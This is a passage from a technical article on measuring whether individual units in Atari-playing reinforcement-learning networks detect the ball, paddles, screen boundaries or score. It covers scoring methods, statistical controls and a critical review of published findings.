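Anand and colleagues used their labels to score whole networks with linear probes. They froze a network, took its 256 output features for each frame, and trained a linear classifier to predict each variable's exact value. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, with no duplicates between the two sets. They dropped variables that hardly changed.

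One of the networks had random weights and no training at all. These are its F1 scores on frames from random play, next to those of a classifier that always guesses the most common value and a network trained directly on the labels:

| Variables | Most common value | Random network | Trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| The player's own position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
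| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives and other displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Average over games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

Being able to read the score from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about the score. Being able to read the ball's location is stronger evidence of learning, because predictions from a random network's features are barely better than guessing for small objects.

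Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. On frames from the trained agents, probes scored an average of 0.27 using the agents' features and 0.38 using the random network's. In Breakout the scores were 0.23 and 0.34, and the trained agent did clearly better only in Tennis. Anand and colleagues call this result preliminary. An agent's features may also encode roughly where the ball is without encoding its exact coordinate in a form that a linear probe can read. A probe also combines all 256 features, so it can't show whether any single unit matches the ball.

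### Lining the labels up with the frame stack

These probes worked on single frames with one label each, but a Q-network's frame stack contains four ball positions. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, labelled the objects in all four frames of 150 Pong inputs. They kept only inputs in which every object was present and none overlapped. This avoids ambiguous pixels but excludes the moments when the ball touches a paddle. It also excludes the moments with no ball, which a presence score needs.

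The analyst can align labels with the stack as follows:

1. Read the memory at the moment the pipeline stores the newest frame, and keep the last four sets of labels next to the last four frames.
2. Take the centre of each object, then multiply columns by 84/160 and rows by 84/210.
3. Draw the labels on a few dozen random stacks and check by eye that they land on the objects.
4. Compute each score against the ball's position in each of the four frames.

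Scores are usually best for the newest of the four input frames, but a channel that relies on motion may match an older frame better. Picking the frame with the best score can produce a good result by luck, so the analyst should pick it using different games from those used for the final score.

### Why overlap fails for a ball

The best-known score for matching channels to objects comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, who studied networks trained on photographs. For each channel $k$ they find the activation level $T_k$ that only 0.5% of all cells, over all images, exceed. They enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image by interpolation and mark the pixels at or above $T_k$, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L(x)$ is the set of pixels that people labelled as the object, the score is the intersection over union:

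$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the two masks always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector if its score exceeds 0.04.

Even a channel that detected the ball perfectly would fail this test. If a 7 by 7 map is stretched evenly over an 84 by 84 frame, each cell covers 12 × 12 = 144 pixels. If the ball covers two of those pixels, the intersection is 2, the union is 144 and the score is 1.4%. Bau and colleagues instead enlarge the map by centring each cell on its receptive field. In this network the centres are eight pixels apart, so each cell covers about 64 pixels and the highest possible score rises to about 3%, which is still below the threshold.

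The activation level can also leave the mask empty in most frames. A channel that marks the ball with exactly one cell in every frame is active in 1 of 49 cells, or 2%. The top 0.5% includes only a quarter of those cells, so the mask would be empty in about three frames out of four. According to Feucht and Bau, the group's later work used the top 1%, which would still leave the mask empty in about half the frames.

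A Pong paddle covers about 12 pixels after shrinking, so by the same arithmetic a perfect paddle channel could reach 8%. A first-layer cell covers only about 18 pixels, so a first-layer ball channel could reach 11%. These differences come from the sizes of the object and the map, not from how well the channel matches the object. Delfosse and colleagues also considered overlap debatable for objects as small as the Pong ball, so they added the five-pixel rule.

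For large objects, the 4% threshold is lenient. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even the best example channels in *Network Dissection* reached only about 30%. Bau and colleagues had already noted that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. A stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, which was their aim, but not for deciding what a particular channel detects.

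Overlap suits objects that cover many pixels, such as the rows of bricks in Breakout or the edges of the playing field. But a channel that is always active along the top of the screen will overlap the top wall whatever it is responding to, so a high overlap score for an object that never moves is weak evidence unless the channel is also tested on a frame where that object has been edited.

### Distance from the peak to the ball

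For a small moving object, it is better to compare positions. If a third-layer map peaks at row $r$ and column $c$, counting from zero, the centre of that unit's receptive field is at row $8r + 17.5$ and column $8c + 17.5$. With the ball at row $y$ and column $x$, the error is

$$d = \sqrt{(8c + 17.5 - x)^2 + (8r + 17.5 - y)^2}$$

The median error over all frames with a visible ball summarises the channel. It can't reach zero, because the patch centres form a grid eight pixels apart. Even a perfect channel is off by about three pixels on average in the middle of the screen, and by more near the edges, where there are no centres. A channel may also respond when the ball is in, for example, the upper left of a unit's patch, which shifts every error by the same amount. The analyst can estimate this shift from some games and subtract it from the errors in others.

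Another common measure is how often the ball lies inside the peak unit's receptive field. It is easy to explain but very generous. A ball at mid-screen lies inside the patches of 25 of the 49 third-layer units, so a peak at a random position would "contain the ball" 51% of the time:

| Layer | Ball at mid-screen | Ball in a corner | Average over the whole screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 400 (1%) | 1 of 400 (0.25%) | 0.9% |
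| Second | 9 of 81 (11%) | 1 of 81 (1.2%) | 5.7% |
| Third | 25 of 49 (51%) | 1 of 49 (2%) | 18% |

A hit rate of 60% would be remarkable in the first layer but would mean little in the third if the ball is usually near the middle. Real peaks aren't random either, and a channel that always peaks at the centre of the map gets a high hit rate in any game where the ball often crosses the centre. The right chance level for a channel is therefore the hit rate its own peaks get when paired with ball positions from other moments.

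### Presence, and the trouble with averages

The usual measure of how well a channel's peak activation shows that the ball is on the screen at all is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a curve that plots the share of ball frames above a threshold against the share of other frames above it, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random frame with the ball has a higher activation than a random frame without it:

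$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0} \sum_{i \in \text{ball}} \; \sum_{j \in \text{no ball}} \left( \mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j] \right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of frames with and without the ball. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Ties matter because many activations are exactly zero. For a single cell of a map, the analyst can replace "the ball is on the screen" with "the ball is in this cell's patch".

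Other scores can look impressive for units that are poor detectors. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For one dense unit, 59 of the 60 photographs that excited it most showed Monarch butterflies. It also had a selectivity of 0.92 on the index

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

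where $\mu_A$ is the unit's average activation for butterflies and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its average for everything else. That means it responded 24 times as strongly to butterflies on average. But those 59 photographs were only 5% of the 1,241 butterflies, and 72 butterflies left the unit at zero. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else.

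Part of the reason is that butterflies made up only 0.17% of the photographs, so even with a low false-alarm rate, false alarms outnumber hits. In Pong, by contrast, the ball is in most frames. If it is on the screen in 80% of them, about 80% of a channel's top frames will contain it even if the channel ignores the ball. Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection, such as informedness, which is the share of frames with the ball that score above a threshold, plus the share of frames without it that score below, minus one. Like the AUC, informedness doesn't depend on how common the ball is.

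They also examined the three units with the highest overlap for buses in three networks. Earlier researchers had defined object detectors as units that were correct for 75% of their top 60 images. None of the three came near that standard, and one scored zero.

### Variance explained for dense units

A dense unit has no map, so the analyst asks how much of its activity a label can predict. If $a_t$ is the activation at step $t$, $\hat a_t$ the prediction from the label and $\bar a$ the average activation, the share of variance explained is

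$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \hat a_t)^2}{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}$$

The simplest model predicts a unit's activation as a linear function of the ball's coordinate, but it misses units that are active only when the ball is in one place, such as the middle of the screen. Dividing the screen into a dozen columns and predicting the unit's average activation in each would detect them. This more flexible model also fits noise, so the analyst should compute $R^2$ on games not used in the fit. On those games, $R^2$ can be negative if the predictions are worse than using the average activation.

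### Four controls

A trained channel should be compared with channels from untrained networks, because random filters can also match the ball. The Breakout ball is a bright dot on black. As it passes under an 8 by 8 filter with random weights, it meets 64 weights for the newest frame, about half of them positive, so nearly every random filter responds at some point, and its response will often peak on the ball. Both networks should be given the same recorded frames, because an untrained network playing for itself would see different ones. The trained channel was the best of many, so the comparison should use the best channel from each of about 20 untrained networks. Bau and colleagues included a randomly weighted AlexNet among the networks they tested.

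As another control, they mixed the 256 channels of a trained layer with a random rotation. The rotated layer contains the same information, since a later layer could undo the rotation, but it had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. An analyst can do the same with the 64 third-layer maps of a Q-network. If random mixtures follow the ball as well as the chosen channel does, that channel is not special.

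The analyst should choose the channel, the threshold and any offset on some games and compute the final score on others. Splitting the frames at random isn't enough, because almost identical neighbouring frames would land on both sides of the split. Separate games can also repeat each other when the agent plays with little randomness, so duplicates are worth removing.

*Shifted traces.* To estimate luck, the analyst slides the labels along the recording by a random amount, at least several seconds, wraps the end round to the beginning and computes the score again. Doing this many times gives

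$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shifts that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of shifts}}$$

Shuffling individual frames makes the chance level look too low, because the ball moves smoothly and 10,000 frames therefore contain far fewer than 10,000 independent observations. Shifting a trace in time keeps the smoothness, but it fails for the score, because a score that climbs throughout a game still resembles any other rising trace after a shift. A better comparison for the score pairs the unit's trace from one game with the score from another, though this can only show whether the unit follows its own game's score more closely than a typical score from another game.

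*Correction for screening.* The network has 160 channels and 512 dense units. If none of these 672 were related to the ball, about 34 would still pass a test at the 5% level. Dividing 5% by 672 fixes this, but the analyst then needs more than 13,000 shifts to reach the required $p$, and a recording of 10,000 steps doesn't have that many. A more practical method is to shift the labels by the same amount for all units, record the highest score, and repeat this 1,000 times. A unit passes if its score with the unshifted labels is higher than 95% of those recorded scores. Scores with different chance levels, such as hit rates from different layers, need separate comparisons.

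The more labels an analyst tests, the more likely it is that a unit will match one by chance. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a follow-up to *Network Dissection*, scored each unit against 1,825 concepts, which makes 934,400 pairs for the 512 units of one layer. An analyst who picks one pair using some games and tests only that pair on other games doesn't need to correct for the number of pairs tried.

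### When two labels move together

None of these controls can separate two objects that move together. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that the two heights have a correlation above 99%. They noticed this because one of their agents, which decides using a readable decision tree, was using the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball.

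A correlation of 0.99 means that the two heights share 98% of their variance. A dense unit that tracks the paddle's height will therefore score almost as well for the ball's, and only the remaining 2% can tell them apart. The analyst can look at the moments when the heights differ, such as just after a bounce or when the opponent misses. It also helps to compute how much the ball adds to a prediction that already uses the paddle:

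$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{ball and paddle}} - R^2_{\text{paddle}}$$

With so little independent movement, this number will often be too small to trust. Hiding the opponent's paddle is a much stronger test.

A convolutional channel is easier to judge. The opponent's paddle moves only up and down, so a channel whose peak follows the ball from left to right can't be tracking that paddle. The player's own paddle is a confound in both games because a good agent keeps it near the ball. Recording with more random actions makes the paddle follow the ball less closely.

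The score in Breakout is harder. Within a game it never falls, the time played only rises, and the bricks only disappear until the wall is cleared. A unit that climbs along with the score could be following any of these, and if it is in the dense layer it also feeds directly into the Q-values, so it may be tracking expected reward. The recording itself offers several ways to separate them:

- While the ball is in flight and hits nothing, time passes but the score and the bricks stay the same. A unit that keeps rising isn't following the score.
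- Bricks are worth one, four or seven points depending on their row. A player can reach 28 points by removing 28 one-point bricks, or four one-point bricks and six four-point ones. A unit that follows the score should respond equally to both.
- Clearing the first wall brings the score to 432, and then a full new wall appears. A unit that follows missing bricks should drop back to its starting level, while one that follows the score should stay high.
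- The expected reward should rise as the ball approaches a brick, before the score changes. Comparing the unit with the highest Q-value at each step shows whether it does the same.

The third comparison needs an agent good enough to clear the wall. Even a unit that passes all four comparisons may be responding to something the analyst didn't label. Replacing the digits on the screen tests more directly whether the unit responds to them.

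### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst records ten games of Pong played by a trained DQN. She uses five of them to compute the median distance between the activation peak and the ball for each of the 64 third-layer channels, and channel 23 has the lowest. She then scores only that channel on the other five games. For comparison, she shifts the labels 1,000 times and also picks and tests the best channel from each of 20 untrained networks in the same way.

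| Score on the test games | Channel 23 | Same channel, shifted labels (best 5%) | Best untrained network of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball inside the peak unit's patch | 86% | 44% | 71% |
| Median distance to the ball | 6 pixels | 22 pixels | 12 pixels |
| AUC for the ball's presence | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Overlap (IoU) | 1.0% | not computed | not computed |

An untrained network reaches a raw hit rate of 71%, so most of the channel's 86% needs no learning. The low overlap is uninformative, because no third-layer channel could pass the 4% threshold for a ball. The AUC is almost the same as for an untrained network, so training has not made the channel noticeably better at detecting whether a ball is present.

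The distance is more informative. No shift came close to it, which gives $p = 1/1001$. It is also half that of the best of the 20 untrained networks, so the chance of an untrained network matching it is probably low, though with only 20 networks $p$ can't be lower than 1/21, just under 5%.

She still has to rule out the paddles. In the shrunken frame, they are near columns 9 and 74, and the walls and digits are above row 14 or below row 77. The patches for the cells in rows 2 to 5 and columns 2 to 4 of the map therefore contain only the background and sometimes the ball. In these 12 cells, the channel is active in 88% of cases when the ball is in the patch and inactive in 97% when it isn't, which gives an informedness of 0.85.

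She concludes that channel 23 responds to the ball and locates it better than untrained channels do. Pong has no other small moving object, so she can't tell whether the channel would respond to any bright dot. She also doesn't yet know whether the network uses the channel to play.

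## What has been found: units for moving objects, boundaries and the score

Researchers have reported single channels that respond to moving objects, to the edges of the screen and, in one network, to the scoreboard. They found nearly all of them by watching activation movies or by looking at patches and weights. They rarely measured how well a channel's activity matched game-state labels, and none of them compared a channel with the best one from an untrained network. For each claim, it is therefore unclear how easily a network could produce the same pictures by accident.

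### A submarine channel in Seaquest

The best-known example comes from the Atari Zoo, which Such and colleagues built to compare networks trained with seven learning algorithms. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X estimate the value of each action. A2C and IMPALA are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly. The other two, an evolution strategy (ES) and a genetic algorithm (GA), make random changes to the weights and favour those that lead to higher scores. The networks all have the convolutional layers of the 2015 network and take the same kind of input, so an analyst can compare them layer by layer.

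In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and has to surface for air. In the activation movie of an Ape-X agent, the brightest channel in the third layer had a spot that moved with the submarine. The patch finder then showed that the patches that activated this channel most strongly contained the submarine.

The patches alone would be weak evidence. Third-layer patches are so large that, if a channel's peaks fell at random, all six of its top patches would contain an object in the middle of the screen 1.8% of the time. The layer has 64 channels, so we would expect about one to do this by chance. The movie is more convincing, because a spot that keeps following the submarine around the screen is much less likely to occur by chance.

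Such and colleagues give no figure for how closely the spot follows the submarine. They also don't say whether the other Ape-X runs contain a similar channel, or whether this one responds to the enemy submarines that appear later in the game. They conclude only that a network sometimes represents an important feature in one place instead of spreading it over many channels, and a single good example is enough to support that.

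### Do evolved networks lack such channels?

Such and colleagues found no submarine channel in the networks trained by ES or the GA, whose activations looked more spread out. The training method could explain this difference. Q-learning calculates the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error, which can shape one filter very precisely, whereas evolution changes all the weights at once, using only a total score as feedback.

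But the evolved agents also played differently. In all three runs of each algorithm, ES, the GA and A2C ended up with the same poor strategy, in which the submarine dives to the bottom and shoots fish until it runs out of air. To compare how the algorithms played, Such and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify the algorithm from a single frame. In Seaquest, most of its errors came from mixing up these three. When the submarine stays near the bottom, someone watching a movie has less movement to match with a bright spot, and representing the submarine's height is less useful to the network.

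| | Ape-X | A2C | ES and GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How training changes the weights | Gradients | Gradients | Random changes and selection |
| First-layer filters in Seaquest | Often structured | Often structured | Less regular |
| Weights on older frames | Weaker | Weaker | No clear difference |
| Play in Seaquest | Surfaces for air | Stays down until the air runs out | Stays down until the air runs out |
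| Submarine channel in the third layer | Found in one agent | Not reported | Not found |

A2C is the useful comparison because it trains with gradients but plays Seaquest as badly as the evolved agents do. A submarine channel in its networks would suggest that the training method explains the difference, and the lack of one would suggest that the strategy does. An analyst could also run the frames from the Ape-X games through the evolved networks. Every network would then receive the same submarine positions, but the networks would still differ in what they had the chance to learn.

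The evidence for a difference in the first layer is better, since part of it is a measurement. Across a sample of games, with three runs for each algorithm, gradient-trained networks had weaker weights on older frames, while evolved networks showed no sign of this pattern. ES included a penalty on large weights, so such a penalty can't fully explain the difference. The evolved filters also looked less regular, even in games where the evolved networks scored about as well as the gradient-trained ones. None of this shows which objects the filters respond to.

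Such and colleagues also ranked 55 games by how much weight DQN's first layer puts on the older frames. Earlier research had used information theory to identify eight games in which DQN relies on memory, and three of those eight were among the top four in the ranking. Direction filters depend on the weights for older frames, so the games near the top are good places to look for them.

### Movement and flicker in the first layer

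The clearest published example of a direction filter is Dammann's Breakout filter, whose large weights shift from the top right to the bottom left over the four frames. It comes from a student report on a Double DQN, a version of DQN with a training target that overestimates values less. He trained the network for 3 million steps over about ten hours. The agent learned to play but was far from expert, and its returns on his chart never rise much above 35.

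Dammann shows the filter and its feature map after 10,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 3 million steps. In the earlier maps, a line at the top of the screen also activates the channel. By 1.5 million steps, he writes, the filter has isolated movement to the bottom left. There is no picture between 1 and 1.5 million steps, so the change could have come at any point in that interval. The picture at 10,000 steps serves as a rough untrained control, since the weights had had little time to change. It is easier to compare with the later pictures than a picture from a separate run would be, because they all show the same channel in the same network.

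He cautions that filters are often ambiguous and don't necessarily detect only one thing. The caution is justified, because he shows two of the network's 32 first-layer filters, with maps for a single game state, and reports no filters for the other three diagonal directions in which the ball travels. A proper test of direction would be to place a ball at the same point in the newest frame, vary its path through the older frames, and compare the activations.

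Another of his experiments gives some idea of how general the filter is. Dammann froze the convolutional layers of the Breakout network and trained new layers on top of them to play Beamrider, a game about shooting approaching spaceships. The agent learned nothing. When he displayed all 32 first-layer maps for a Beamrider frame, they picked out the player's position and horizontal lines, but none picked out the enemies. This surprised him, because the enemies are about as big as the Breakout ball and move in similar ways.

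If the Breakout filter responded to every small object moving down and to the left, it should respond to some of these enemies, but the single frame may not have contained one moving in the right direction at the right speed. The agent's failure is evidence from the whole of training rather than one frame, but it doesn't show which layer was at fault, because the second and third layers were frozen too. With the same frozen layers, the agent did learn to some extent in Ms. Pac-Man, though it did notably worse than one trained normally. The evidence supports only the claim that the filter responds to the ball moving down and left in Breakout.

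Such and colleagues found a first-layer filter that responds to blinking in a Rainbow agent that played Seaquest. The image patches that activated it most showed the submarine blinking shortly before it ran out of air, and the oxygen meter, which blinks when it is low. They call the filter both an oxygen detector and a detector of blinking objects. The second description is better because a first-layer unit covers only 8 by 8 pixels, and the submarine and the meter look nothing alike but both change brightness between frames. The filter's activation would still rise whenever oxygen was low, so an analyst who saw only a trace of its activation could easily conclude that it measured oxygen.

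### Ball and paddle information in Pong

Only one of these studies, *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021), scores individual channels against labelled positions. It compared DQNs trained on Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders with the brain activity of six people playing the same games in a scanner. Each network trained for 25 million steps, about eight times as long as Dammann's. Cross and colleagues ran recordings of the human play through the networks, and in Pong they labelled the ball's position and velocity and the positions of both paddles.

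Cross and colleagues first compared whole layers. For every pair of frames, they correlated the distance between the labels with the difference between the activations. The rank correlation was 0.06 for the raw pixels, 0.53 for the third convolutional layer and 0.55 for the dense layer. Two frames with similar ball and paddle positions therefore tend to produce similar activations in the later layers, even though their pixels may hardly overlap. Some of the increase could come from the architecture alone, because a third-layer unit covers a large patch of the image and responds similarly to nearby ball positions even with random weights. They didn't test an untrained copy of the network, so the size of this effect is unknown.

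For single channels they used mutual information:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $A$ is an activation, $B$ is a label such as the ball's height, and $p(a,b)$ is how often the two values occur together. The result is zero only if the activation and the label are independent. Unlike a correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships.

Cross and colleagues calculated this for each of the 49 cells in a channel's map and averaged the results. This gave each of the 64 third-layer channels one score for the ball's position, one for its velocity and one for the paddles. Channels with higher scores were also better at predicting brain activity in all six participants. Cross and colleagues were looking for this relationship, and they don't name any channel as a ball channel.

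Their scores would also be a poor way to find one, because averaging over cells favours channels whose units all carry a little information over channels in which a few cells carry a lot. A channel can also score well for the ball by responding to a paddle, since the paddles and the ball move together in Pong. The data do show that the information about objects varies from channel to channel. One could answer the question about single channels from the same recordings by using the peak-distance score and an untrained control.

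### Boundaries or plain edges

Such and colleagues report that some first-layer filters detect the edges of the screen. They suggest that these filters act as location anchors, fixed reference points that later layers could use to locate other things. Their example is the filter in the Rainbow agent for Seaquest whose activation always peaks at the same place.

A plain edge detector could produce the same result, because the patch finder records only the strongest response in each frame. Suppose a filter responds to every horizontal edge, with an activation of 5.0 at the border of the playing field and 4.8 at twenty other edges. The patch finder would return the border every time, and the filter would seem to respond only to the border. Ruling this out requires checking the whole feature map to confirm that activation is low at other edges with the same contrast. In a padded network, the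 zeros beyond the border could also cause a peak at a fixed position.

An anchor is plausible for the later convolutional layers, because they need a visible landmark to detect that an object is near the border. But Such and colleagues only suggested this and didn't check whether any later unit depends on the filter.

Dammann's second Breakout filter is easier to classify. He describes it as responding to horizontal parts of the screen, and its map is active at both the player's paddle and the borders of the bricks. The paddle moves and isn't a boundary, so the filter is an ordinary edge detector. It was already responding to horizontal lines by half a million steps, about a million steps before the direction filter settled. Dammann suggests it learned this sooner because the lines are much larger than the ball. The lines are also in every frame, so training adjusts the filter's response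 to them at every update.

Cross and colleagues report that third-layer filter 40 in the network for Enduro, a driving game, detects other cars and the sides of the road. It was among the best filters for predicting brain activity in every participant. Their evidence for what it detects is a guided-backpropagation image, which shows the pixels that contributed to a strong response. The driver has to avoid both cars and roadsides, so the filter might respond to obstacles in general. But both also have strong edges, and the image can't show whether the filter responds to those instead.

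Nobody has found a convincing wall unit in Pong or Breakout, perhaps because the walls never move and so no unit has to detect them. If a ball moving upwards at a certain height always bounces back, the later weights can learn this from the ball's position and direction alone. The wall could then affect the action values without any unit responding to its pixels.

In Breakout, the boundary formed by the bricks changes during the game, because the player can dig a tunnel through them and send the ball behind them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) presents heatmaps that divide the network's output among the input pixels. Early in the game, the heatmaps highlight the ball, and they highlight the paddle only briefly, when the ball is coming down close to it. While the agent is digging, they highlight the ball and the tunnel. This analysis does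 not cover individual convolutional units, but the gap in the bricks would be a better target for a search than the side walls, which don't change.

### One channel for the scoreboard

Cross and colleagues report that third-layer filter 56 in their Enduro network detects the score at the bottom of the screen. It is the only score channel reported in these studies, and the evidence is again a guided-backpropagation image. None of the studies reports a unit whose activation varies with the value of the score.

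The Enduro recordings couldn't have shown this anyway, because the digits in the input never changed. Cross and colleagues had copied the scoreboard from one reference frame into every frame before running the recordings through the network. They did this to keep the network's Q-values useful for comparison with the players' brain activity. After a player has passed 200 cars in the first level or 300 in the second, flags appear on the scoreboard and the game gives no more points until the day ends, and the network then predicted no further reward.

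Filter 56 was one of the worst at predicting brain activity in five of the six participants, which the paper attributes to the score going along with reward without causing it. But a filter that responds mainly to a scoreboard that never changes will produce a nearly constant map, which can't predict brain activity that varies. The filter might have done better with the original frames.

The flags are better evidence that the network uses the scoreboard. When they appeared, the predicted reward dropped to zero, so something in the network must respond to them. The flags are large and unusual, and they mean that no more points can be earned that day, whereas a change in one digit gives the driver very little information. Training was therefore much more likely to produce a response to the flags than to the digits. Cross and colleagues don't identify the units responsible.

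### What the dense units attend to in Pong

Beylier and colleagues measured how much the score, the ball, the paddles and the walls contribute to the dense units of Pong agents. They call the resulting measures attention-oriented metrics (ATOMs). The agents learned with A2C, so they output action probabilities instead of Q-values, but they too have three convolutional layers followed by a dense one. The game was a copy of Pong in three versions, with 50 trained agents for each:

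- The first has the usual rules and one ball.
- The second adds another ball that is worth no points.
- In the third, the extra ball gives the agent a point when it hits the ball and costs it a point when it misses. This ball passes straight through the opponent's paddle.

The method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a quantity at one layer and divides it among the units of the layer before:

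$$\rho_i = \sum_j \rho_j \, \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}, \qquad c_{ij} = a_i \max(0, w_{ij})$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$, $c_{ij}$ is its contribution to $j$ with negative weights set to zero, and $\rho_j$ is the relevance already assigned to $j$. A unit that supplies 30% of the positive input to $j$ receives 30% of $j$'s relevance.

For each of their 150 labelled inputs, they divided the network's output among the dense units and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of it. They then gave each of these units, one at a time, a relevance of 1 and traced it back to the pixels. An object's value for a unit is the average relevance of the object's pixels, leaving out pixels with no relevance. To get the object's final value, they weighted the units by their share of the output and averaged over all inputs.

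Agents attended most to the ball that brings points in the first two versions, but slightly more to the extra ball in the third. Trained agents usually attended to a ball alone, a ball and their own paddle, or a ball and the opponent's paddle. They began attending to their own paddle late in training, at about the time their results improved.

The measure also matched the agents' behavior. Beylier and colleagues created 100 situations in which both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents whose dense units gave more weight to one ball tended to choose that ball. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it.

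The low rank of the walls is harder to interpret, because the measure averages over pixels. As an invented example, suppose a unit assigns 0.2 of its relevance to a ball of two pixels and 0.6 to a wall of 300 pixels. The ball scores 0.1 and the wall 0.002, although the wall has three times as much relevance in total. The total relevance of each object would be worth reporting alongside the average.

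Agents trained on the third version gave more attention to the displayed scores than the others did, so Beylier and colleagues repeated the choice between two balls while changing only the digits on the screen. They used every combination of 0 to 20 for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent, 861 in total. Each of the 50 agents faced the same 100 situations with each combination, making 86,100 choices per agent. The digits changed which ball the agents hit, and the pattern differed between groups of agents. One group mostly chose the ordinary ball until its own displayed score came close to 40, just before the end of the game, and then tended to choose the extra one. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent's displayed score was above or below 10.

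Since only the digits changed, these networks must have used the displayed score. The size of the effect is less clear, because Beylier and colleagues rescaled each agent's choices before grouping the agents.

The experiment still doesn't identify a score unit. Relevance measures how much each pixel contributes to a unit's activation in a given frame. The digits can contribute a lot to a unit that doesn't follow their value, since a 3 and an 8 may add the same amount. The formula also ignores negative weights, so it would miss a unit that certain digits switch off. Finding a unit that follows the score would require recording the dense activations during the 861 combinations and checking which ones change with the number.

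### Expert Pong with random filters

A 2026 result weakens the case for treating object-like channels as evidence of learning. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) used the convolutional architecture of the 2015 DQN with random filters that were never trained. Only the later layers learned, using PPO. Three of these networks finished with average results of +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7 in Pong, where the maximum is +21.

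An agent can therefore play Pong very well without any trained ball channel. Its random filters still respond to the ball, and the later layers can combine those responses. The three networks were selected, since only about three of 20 random starts passed an early screening. But only two of 14 networks with trainable filters reached expert level in the same software, so the training set-up was difficult for both kinds of network.

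The dense layer of the random-filter networks was unusually simple. Only 5, 7 and 11 of its 64 neurons were active (average activation above 0.01) in the three networks above. Switching off all the active neurons reduced the result to −21, the worst possible. This drop is not very informative, because almost no information about the screen can pass through a layer whose active neurons are all off.

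Norton also examined single neurons in another Pong agent, which had only three active ones. The activity of two differed clearly depending on whether the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still. The third neuron's activity hardly differed between actions, but had a correlation of 0.52 with the agent's estimate of future reward. Switching off that neuron alone reduced the agent's result from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton didn't test whether any of the neurons followed the ball or a paddle.

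A search in the dense layer should therefore test expected reward as a label, as well as the ball, the paddles and the score. It should also check whether the network uses the active units it finds. In Freeway, an agent that always moves up gets about 65% of the best possible reward without using the picture. Some of Norton's Freeway agents had active dense neurons that could be switched off without changing the result.

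### How strong the three kinds of claim are

Claims about moving objects have the best support. The submarine channel and the direction filter come from different games and training algorithms, and both have evidence that is less likely to mislead than a set of patches. The channel has a spot that follows the submarine, and the filter has weights that shift from frame to frame. The most important missing evidence is a comparison with an untrained network. This would be easy to add for the submarine channel, because the Atari Zoo already includes the Ape-X networks from before training. An analyst could run the same Seaquest frames through them and check how well their best channel follows the submarine.

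It is well established that first-layer filters respond to edges, but calling one a boundary detector requires showing that it responds more strongly to the boundary than to similar edges elsewhere on the screen. Neither Such and colleagues nor Dammann has shown this, and Dammann's own map is evidence against it.

The claim for a score unit is the weakest of the three because it rests on one channel and one kind of image, with a scoreboard that never changed. There is stronger evidence that whole networks respond to the score. Beylier and colleagues changed the displayed score and the agents' choices changed with it, which is a more direct test than anyone has made of the submarine channel or the edge filters.

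## Testing a unit by editing the frame or the activation

A recording can show that a channel is active where the ball is without showing that the ball causes the activity. The ball and the paddles move together in recorded play, so the channel may be responding to a paddle instead. A recording also doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses the channel's activations, since the later layers may give them weights close to zero.

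*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for studying the inner workings of networks into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. To test a unit in a Q-network, an analyst has to intervene. She can edit the frame and read the unit's activation to learn what drives the unit, or edit the activation and read the Q-values to learn what the network uses the unit for. One result doesn't imply the other. For example, a channel can respond only to the ball and have no influence on play.

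### Building frames that could occur in the game

To move the ball, it is better to edit the original 160 by 210 frames and run them through the usual pipeline than to erase the ball from the 84 by 84 input and draw a new one elsewhere. Shrinking a frame blurs the ball, so one drawn directly into the smaller input is a poor imitation.

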